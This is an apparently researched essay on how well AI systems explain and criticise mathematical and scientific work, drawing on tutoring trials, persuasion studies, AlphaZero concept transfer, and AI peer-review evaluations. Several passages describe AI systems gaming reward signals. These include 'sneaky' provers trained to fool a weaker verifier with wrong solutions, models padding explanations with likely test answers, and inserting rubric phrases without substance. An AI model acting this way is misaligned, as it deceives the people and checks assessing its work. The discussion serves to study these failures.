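In October, First Proof tested newer systems on ten new problems. This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but it received full marks for exposition on only four, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In its announcement of the results, First Proof (2026) called exposition "generally weak" and added that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average exposition scores.

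The systems had improved more clearly at crediting earlier work. In June, several solutions to the Möbius band problem had followed a paper by Richard Schwartz without acknowledging it, sometimes line by line and with the same labels. By October, First Proof found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better. Still, only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra along with other models, had seven, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

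It is hard to know whether the writing also improved, because there were no exposition scores in June to compare with October's and the problems were different. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches for similar reasons. The next batch, planned for January 2027, may at least provide a second set of exposition scores.

First Proof was also not designed to compare AI writing with human writing. The referees in June knew that each solution came from an AI system, though not which one. The human solutions had been refereed separately, and some authors revised theirs in response. The AI systems had no chance to revise. When a referee wrote that a solution was above average for a human, this was an impression rather than the result of a blind comparison.

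We also don't know how much better the systems would write if asked to explain. First Proof mostly measures how they write when their main task is to get a proof right, and they may be able to write more clearly than that. The mathematician who had Claude rewrite one of OpenAI's October papers got a clearer version.

### What students learn from AI tutors

Experiments with students can measure the effect of an explanation more directly, because researchers can test what the students know afterwards. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. One week, half the students took a lesson at home with an AI tutor while the other half attended a class built around group activities. The next week, they swapped. On tests taken straight after each lesson, students gained more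 than twice as much from the AI tutor as from the class. They typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson with the AI tutor, compared with an hour in class.

The comparison was demanding, since students usually learn more in such classes than in ordinary lectures. But the instructors had written step-by-step solutions into the AI tutor's instructions so that it would not have to work them out. The tutor presented their explanations to one student at a time, at the student's own pace, and answered questions about them. Explaining a solution this way is valuable, but it requires a different skill from finding the explanation.

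Students can also use a language model to avoid learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some had access to an ordinary chat interface for GPT-4, some to a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and some to neither. On the practice problems, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the version with hints scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower, and those who had used the version with hints scored about the same.

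The two trials are less contradictory than they look, because the Harvard tutor taught students new material, while the Turkish students were practising what a teacher had just taught and could ask the ordinary version for the answer. The practice scores also show that testing people while they still have the AI system is misleading.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports the trial that comes closest to a direct comparison with human explainers. In five British secondary schools, 165 students got help by text chat after making mistakes in mathematics. Either a human tutor wrote the messages, or Google's LearnLM model drafted them and a human tutor checked them before they were sent. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no change. Students solved about 66% of new problems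 on the next topic after help from the model, compared with about 61% after help from a tutor alone.

This measures explanation better than a score on the original problem does, because the students had to apply what they had learned to something new. But the trial was small, and the difference could easily shrink in a larger one. The human tutors were professionals doing their ordinary job by text message rather than the best mathematics teachers in the country, and they remained responsible for what the model sent.

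*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a review by Stanford researchers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Many such studies used older models. The three trials described above used models from 2023 to 2025, and current ones make far fewer mathematical mistakes, so the trials may understate how well AI can now teach.

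### Simple summaries and the feeling of understanding

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the short summaries for general readers that accompany papers in a leading American journal with summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the same papers' abstracts. GPT-4's summaries were simpler, and people who read them understood the science better and described the papers in more detail in their own words. This is direct evidence that an AI system can explain research to lay readers better than the published summaries do. But the scientists who write those summaries are rarely chosen for their skill at explaining things, so outperforming them is a modest achievement.

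Simplifying a result can make it less accurate. If the patients in a trial improved after taking a drug, a summary that says the drug is effective goes further than the evidence, because it turns a past result in particular patients into a general rule. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models for changes like this. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical papers. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralise more.

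Again, the models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But this complicates the finding about GPT-4's simple summaries, because leaving out qualifications makes a text easier to read and so could raise readers' scores on a comprehension test. Researchers would need to ask readers when the result does not apply, as well as what it is.

Readers can't easily notice such gaps, because they tend to think an explanation is good if it is easy to follow. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two videos about why calico cats are almost always female. The instructor used the same script in both, but spoke fluently in one and read haltingly from notes in the other. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember about twice as much as the other group predicted, but both groups remembered about the same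 amount.

AI systems nearly always write fluently, and they can write as much as anyone wants. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice questions and judge whether the answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. The Turkish students similarly misjudged their own learning. Those who had used the ordinary version of GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

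One remedy is to make people explain things themselves. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. An AI tutor could easily ask its students to do this. By contrast, a study that only asks readers which of two explanations they prefer will tend to reward the more fluent writer.

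### A blind comparison with the best human expositors

None of these studies compared AI systems with the best human explainers. To do so, researchers could choose recent results that few readers already know. For each result, they would get one explanation from a mathematician or scientist with an outstanding reputation for exposition and another from an AI system. Both would work from the same original proof or data, have the same page limit and be allowed to draw figures. Both could also revise after a referee's comments, since First Proof gave only people that chance.

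The researchers would have to choose the human authors in advance, because if they picked the best human account after seeing the scores, some of its success would be luck. Independent experts should also check both accounts for errors before anyone else reads them, because readers would readily learn the errors in a clear but false account.

Hiding who wrote each text would take some effort. One First Proof referee objected to the phrase "it structurally mandates" as unnatural, and a reader who recognises such phrasing may become less charitable. Copy-editing could remove some of these clues, but it might also remove Tao's friction. It may be better to leave the texts unedited, ask readers afterwards who they think wrote each one, and check whether the result depends on their guesses.

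The researchers would then randomly assign readers to the two accounts and test them some weeks later, without the text or any AI system to help. The test could cover what happens if a hypothesis is dropped, or whether the same idea works on a related problem. Someone who has seen neither account should write the questions. A third group should get only the statement of the result, to show which questions readers can answer without an explanation, like the earlier one about even numbers.

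Such a test needs many readers. Under the usual statistical conventions, each group needs roughly 16/d² readers, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A large difference of d = 0.5 would take about 64 readers in each group, and a more plausible d = 0.3 would take about 178. Few specialised fields could provide that many. Fewer readers would be enough if each one read several results, some explained by people and some by AI, because researchers could then compare each reader's scores on the two kinds of explanation. The test would need several results in any case, because a difference on a single theorem might only reflect one author's good idea about that theorem.

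A written account also leaves out what may be an AI system's main advantage, its ability to answer each reader's questions. A second version of the test could let readers talk to the author, whether human or AI. For a fair comparison, the human experts would need enough time to answer everyone properly, which would be expensive. If the AI system won only when the experts were short of time, that would show it was more available than they were, but not that it explained better.

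## How a system could be trained to explain

A blind trial with hundreds of readers could show how well an AI system explains things, but it is far too slow to use for training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a system may make millions of attempts. Formal proofs are easy to score because a program can check each one with almost no computation and assign a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.

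That reward is the same however hard the proof is to read. Alpöge's 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis and the 76,000-line rewrite would both get a 1. Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could understand in a lifetime, because nothing in their training favours readable proofs. That worry is fair for a system trained only on the checker's result, but developers could also score the explanation in several ways.

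### Asking readers for a rating

Developers already train chat models on people's preferences. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the chat model's reward in training. The same method would work for explanations, with readers judging how clear or instructive a text is.

Readers overrate fluent explanations, as the videos about calico cats showed. They may also reward persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3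 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

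False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Training a system to raise people's ratings of how much they learned would therefore favour making more claims, with little pressure for them to be true.

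Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any model on these ratings. They instructed their AI systems to persuade, and mathematicians reading a proof in their own field would presumably catch more errors than members of the public do in a political argument. But the study also gives a reason to distrust immediate reactions. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

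### Testing what a learner can do

Instead of asking readers what they thought of an explanation, researchers can test them:

gain = score on new problems after the explanation − score before it

Subtracting the earlier score stops knowledgeable readers from making a poor explanation look good. The problems have to be new because readers can repeat the explanation's own examples from memory.

Ratings and gain can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose two groups of readers learn why the first n odd numbers add up to n². Explanation A is a polished page with several examples, the induction proof and a little history. Explanation B has readers draw the L-shapes and work out how many pebbles the next layer needs before telling them. Everyone then answers questions about cubes and other problems that the theorem alone doesn't settle. With invented numbers, the results might be:

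| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 100 | 86 | 69 |
| Score before | 40% | 40% |
| Score after | 46% | 61% |
| Gain in points | 6 | 21 |

Training on ratings would favor texts like A, while training on gain would favor texts like B. Adding the two scores still favors A, which gets 86 + 6 = 92, while B gets 69 + 21 = 90. B scores higher only if each point of gain counts for more than 17/15, or about 1.13, points of rating.

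Some of the gain may not come from the explanation. If a third group saw only the theorem and improved from 40% to 44%, perhaps because the first test gave them practice, the explanations themselves would have added about 2 and 17 points.

The main problem with human learners is the amount of time they would need. If training used 10,000 explanations and 20 people spent half an hour on each, it would take 100,000 hours, and an average over 20 people would still be very noisy. A language model could stand in for the human learner. Besides saving time, this would let researchers give A and B to identical copies of the same learner. A person who tries B after reading A has already learned from A.

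Tests on a simulated learner can also give misleading results. If the learner was trained on most of published mathematics, it may already be able to answer the questions, so even an excellent explanation would not improve its answers. The system writing the explanations might score better by including answers to likely test questions than by explaining anything. It might also learn to use wording that improves the simulated learner's answers but is useless to people. Researchers could reduce these problems by using a weaker learner and writing fresh questions, but they would still have to check the results with human readers.

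### Convincing a weaker checker

Another option is to train a system to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models and grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Current models are far stronger, but the experiment still shows what can go wrong when correctness is the only reward.

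The researchers first trained a model only to get correct answers. It got good at the problems, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the final answers were right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

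The researchers then set up a game in which a large model, the prover, played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role it had to write a correct solution, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that looked correct. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a solution fitted its role.

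In the version that worked best, the reward depended on V, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch:

- If V is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is V.
- If V is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V.
- If V is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions with V equal to 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and only the first is wrong. The rewards are −1.5, 0.5 and −1. The third solution is correct but gets a penalty because it didn't convince the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest provers' solutions, to make it better at catching sneaky ones.

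Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, and suggest that one way to avoid it is to separate the model's working from the proof it presents to readers.

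A stricter reward, which gave the same penalty to every solution that didn't fit its prover's role, worked less well. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool, although better settings might have fixed either problem. Clear writing helps the prover when the verifier is easily confused, but not when the verifier is Lean's kernel, which can check 17 million lines without losing track.

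This game trains a model to write solutions that are easy to check, which is only part of explaining. Like the reader in Bourbaki's remark, a contractor may correctly accept a solution without understanding why it works. The training also requires problems with known answers, and it produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions.

### Rubrics and compression

A rubric lists what a good explanation should contain and gives marks for each item. A language model decides which items an explanation contains and adds up the marks. Based on the First Proof referees' complaints, a rubric could give marks for stating the main idea, spending most of the text on the hardest step, summarising the argument accurately and naming any well-known conjecture it relies on.

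Rubrics are easy to apply and can catch omissions, but a system can learn to include the expected phrases without the substance. If it writes "the key idea is" in front of a routine step, a grader that can't follow the proof may still give the mark. Rubrics are also hardest to write for new discoveries. The experts in the DiscoverPhysics study could list what a good explanation of each simulated world should contain because the laws were already known. Nobody could have written such a list for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came out.

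Compression scores, such as those of Aryal and of Aksenov and colleagues, don't require anyone to know the explanation in advance. Rewarding a system for compression could easily make its explanations worse, since the readable edition of the shortened Riemann hypothesis proof is much longer than the compact one. The scores might still be useful as a small part of the reward, to encourage systems to write reusable lemmas.

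### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

These methods need a text or a proof to score, but some systems that far surpass people produce neither. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and gives no reasons for its choices. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that human players didn't already have.

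They compared the continuations AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, such that at every step

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activity during the preferred continuation and a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers chose the v that satisfied these conditions with the least weight on the units. Each v is a candidate concept, something the preferred continuation has more of. For concepts about avoiding a danger, they reversed the inequality.

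They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test measures a learner's gain with a simulated learner, although the researchers used it to select concepts and not as a reward. It eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

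Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and solved new ones on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
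| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king's defences enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later and still come out better. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, and later solved two of four new ones.

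Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. A position also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores could underestimate what the players learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final phase and then chose another. It also warns that teaching a network may be inherently different from teaching people.

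The method produced no written explanations, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. The researchers admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that language models may use some distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, even if researchers can locate them in the network and measure their effects. Nobody yet knows how common such distinctions are. At least some of the chess concepts were hard to describe, but the grandmasters could learn them from examples.

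Language models may be easier to learn from than AlphaZero, because they start from human writing. Gamburd describes a test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a prover must settle a conjecture of Ramanujan's without outside data or theory. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because the known proofs of such results depend on theories that people built over time. If he is right, systems that can prove these theorems will probably rely on many concepts that mathematicians already share.

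### What Go players learned without explanations

The board game Go provides a much larger record of people learning from superhuman systems. No person has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale of playing strength, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Since 2017, professionals have been able to study with programs that estimate the chance of winning after each move but don't explain their estimates.

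Professional Go players nevertheless made better decisions after superhuman AI arrived, and they made more moves nobody had tried before. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found this in more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports a causal link. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

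In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard opening patterns (the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board) in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon made up 18.7% of those played. Variety fell sharply, as the combined share of the four most common patterns rose from about 8–13% to as much as 37%.

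The strongest players changed most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their choices, so only the strongest players can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it. This is plausible, but the data only record what people played, so they don't measure understanding. The strongest players may have spent more time with the programs. Earlier research, some of it on Go, had suggested that less skilled people benefit most from AI.

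Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professional Go players now train by copying the moves that programs suggest, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the AI's choices over 37% of the time. A magazine article quoted in towforce's *Article* (2026) says that even Shin does not understand all of the AI's moves.

People can improve a lot without an explanation, so rewarding a system for how much a learner improves won't necessarily reward explanation. A player who memorises an opening will do better in positions that follow from it, and a student will do better with an answer key. For the reward to favour explanation, the learner has to be tested on problems where memorised or copied answers don't help.

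### When the measure becomes the target

Each of these scores measures explanation indirectly, and training a system to increase a score can make that score less informative. Tao applies Goodhart's law to mathematics, in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the past, solving a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and led to textbooks, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable guide to overall progress. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to break this link, because generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory and AI companies have financial reasons to pursue results that are easy to advertise.

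Kirchner and colleagues tested something very like this by rewarding provers only for convincing the verifier, whether or not their solutions were correct. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, provers could learn to convince it while getting fewer than one in five answers right. They could do this until the fourth round of verifier training. A verifier ten times larger was not fooled this way after its first round of training, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed.

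Ratings are probably the easiest of the scores to inflate, because persuasive writing raises them even when it teaches nothing. Rubrics and compression at least reward particular features of a text, but a system can produce those features without helping a reader. A verifier that keeps training against a sneaky prover should be harder to fool, though it mainly protects against wrong answers. Learner's gain is the most promising reward, because helping someone solve unfamiliar problems is very close to what explaining means. But it is reliable only if the system can't predict the questions and the learner resembles the people who will read the explanation.

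Acceptance by other mathematicians may be harder still to game. Tao points out that authors and their tools can encourage it but can't optimise it alone, because other people have to digest a result and use it in their own work. But that process is much too slow to serve as a reward. A practical compromise would be to train on simulated learners and regularly test the explanations on human readers, whose scores never enter the reward. If the simulated learners kept improving and the human readers did not, the developers would know to change the simulated learner or the test.

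## How AI systems criticise scientific work

An explanation succeeds only if readers learn from it, and finding that out takes time. Some criticism is much easier to score, because a step in a calculation is either right or wrong. But it may take decades to find out whether a critic was right to call a correct result unimportant. A system could be superhuman at some criticism and poor at the rest, so it helps to separate four kinds:

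- finding an error in a step, such as a wrong sign in a derivation
- finding a counterexample, which is a case where a general claim fails
- challenging a method or assumption, such as a drug trial's choice of patients
- judging importance, or offering a rival account that explains the evidence better

### Why knowledge depends on criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that evidence can refute a general theory but never prove it. However many white swans we see, the next one could be black, and a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. He thought knowledge grows when people propose bold theories, try hard to refute them and keep the ones that survive.

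Imre Lakatos showed in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) that a refutation can also improve a theorem. His main example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

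The hollow cube is a counterexample to Euler's formula, and we learn more by asking which step of the proof fails than by declaring that the cube isn't a proper solid. A well-known proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, because its inner and outer surfaces never meet. The counterexample reveals the hidden assumption that every solid's surface can be flattened this way, and mathematicians can restate the theorem for solids whose surfaces can be.

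In later work, Lakatos argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one conflicting observation. On this view, the most effective way to criticise a theory is to propose a better one. For example, astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory until Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

Science also needs critics who have no rival theory to offer. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) note that the sociologist Robert Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science. Its most familiar form is peer review, in which experts criticise a paper before publication.

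### From a paper to a list of objections

In 2025, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review, clearly labelled, alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the system worked:

1. It converted the PDF into text, so that the model had two versions of every equation and table.
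2. The model went through the paper five times, looking for faults in the framing of the problem, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the claims and their significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft with a list of strengths and a list of weaknesses.
4. It checked the draft for unsupported claims and misreadings of the paper, then wrote the final version.

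The whole job took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

A long proof may need more careful checking than a model can do in one pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) therefore divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate agents check each part with the whole paper as context. Another agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented references.

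The system also has to decide which objections matter most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) made its AI reviewers choose by allowing them at most five criticisms per paper. Each criticism had to be supported by quotations from the paper, its code or other sources.

These systems mainly use general-purpose models with detailed instructions, but developers can also train a model specifically to criticise. The simplest way is to train it to imitate human reviews. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, was trained this way on about 79,000 conference reviews, mostly of machine-learning papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in machine-learning papers, and OpenReviewer-8B found 1.7% of them. Its size probably explains part of this, but imitation training also rewards a model for sounding like a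 referee, whether or not it finds any errors.

A more direct way is to plant errors and reward the critic for finding them. Suppose it gains 1 for each real error and loses c for each false alarm. If an objection has probability p of being right, raising it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a critic receives a reward of 1 for reporting a real error and a penalty of c for reporting a false one. Its expected reward for reporting an error is positive only if the probability that the error is real is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the critic should report an error when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 4, when it is more than 80% sure. The developers' choice of c determines how cautious the critic becomes. However, if a supposedly sound paper contains an error that nobody has noticed, the critic loses reward for finding it.

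A critic can also learn from errors that another model writes to fool it. OpenAI trained a verifier this way in a game against a "sneaky prover". Small trained critics remain weak. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that one with 8 billion parameters caught 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, but this was still 6 percentage points more than an untrained reviewing system caught using a model about fifty times larger.

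### Catching errors without raising false alarms

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 papers are flawed. A critic catches 80 of these and wrongly objects to 45 (5%) of the 900 sound papers.

| | Critic objects | Critic doesn't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose an AI critic checks 1,000 papers, 100 of which are flawed. It flags 125 papers, and 80 of those are flawed. Its recall, the share of flawed papers that it flags, is 80/100, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged papers that are flawed, is 80/125, or 64%. Precision depends on how common flaws are. If only 10 of the 1,000 papers were flawed, the same critic would flag 8 of them along with about 50 sound papers, so only about 14% of the flagged papers would be flawed.

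Running an AI critic repeatedly raises recall but can create a lot of work. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to check about 100 possible problems. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them caught the error.

### Errors in a step

Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI critics by planting 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all more recent than the models' training data. The errors ranged from typos and wrong signs to percentages that add up to more than 100. To count false alarms, the researchers also gave the critics clean copies.

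The best system in astrophysics was the researchers' own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and checks calculations with code. It found 71% of the errors. The best in machine learning was GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, which found 81%. Detailed instructions more than doubled the share of astrophysics errors found by Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs, from 29% with a one-sentence request for a referee report to 61%. Claude Code had the same tools both times, but it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers when given detailed instructions and none when given the one-sentence request.

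For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. This figure isn't comparable with the 5% in the example above, which is a share of papers rather than objections. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. No human referees took the test, so the results can't show whether any system is superhuman.

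Planted errors may also differ from the ones scientists make. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 errors in mathematics and computer science papers that had led to published corrections or retractions. PAT found 26, while the same underlying model found 16 when given a single request. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim when given a single request, but PAT found a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The test measured only recall, and the model may have seen some of the corrections in training.

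Google also offered an earlier version of PAT to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, STOC (theory) and ICML (machine learning). In a survey, 12% of STOC respondents and 35% of ICML respondents said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author said it had found a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months. But only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

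In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), the author gave several AI systems four published economics papers, each with an error that the author had helped to identify or correct. None found a true error without substantial guidance. Every system initially endorsed the proof in a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole. The way the systems were prompted may partly explain why these results were worse than PAT's, since asking whether a result is correct doesn't tell a model where or how to look.

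Attempts to find errors in published work differ just as much in precision. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 machine-learning papers and found an average of 4.7 apparent mistakes per paper. Experts examined 316 of these and confirmed 83%. If that rate held throughout, about 3.9 of the 4.7 were real. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes having AI check a few dozen papers. It reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and long doubted.

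In November, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that an astrophysicist examined a few of them and found that the AI system had made mistakes. The first "error" on the list was one paper's statement that some simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist thought the statement was perhaps generous, but the paper had evidence for it. Nobody has checked enough of the 872 to estimate what fraction are real errors, so the number is only a count of claimed errors.

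The best evidence that AI can find errors that experts miss comes from a test of problem-solving. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of them. The researchers had first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. GPT-6 Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

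Where GPT-6 Astra correctly contradicted an expert, its answer was a very useful criticism, though it was not intended as one. The researchers looked again because the answers disagreed, so they could have missed any error that GPT-6 Astra and a specialist both made. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra also wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible.

In concrete calculations, AI systems can catch errors that leading specialists overlook in their own work. To show that AI systems are superhuman at finding errors in general, researchers would have to test the best systems and the best referees on the same mix of flawed and sound papers.

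### Counterexamples

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples. The examples in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) include the Jacobian conjecture and Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The unit distance conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Finding arrangements with more such pairs than it allows refutes it.

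Gowers warns that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some size N is a sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that no such N exists, by giving one. But the difficult part was showing that each large odd number is a sum of three primes, so we call the result a theorem. By that standard, the major results since August include both kinds. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gives a flow that blows up, and its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a fast method, so both are close to counterexamples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more like Vinogradov's theorem, because it had to cover infinitely many zeros.

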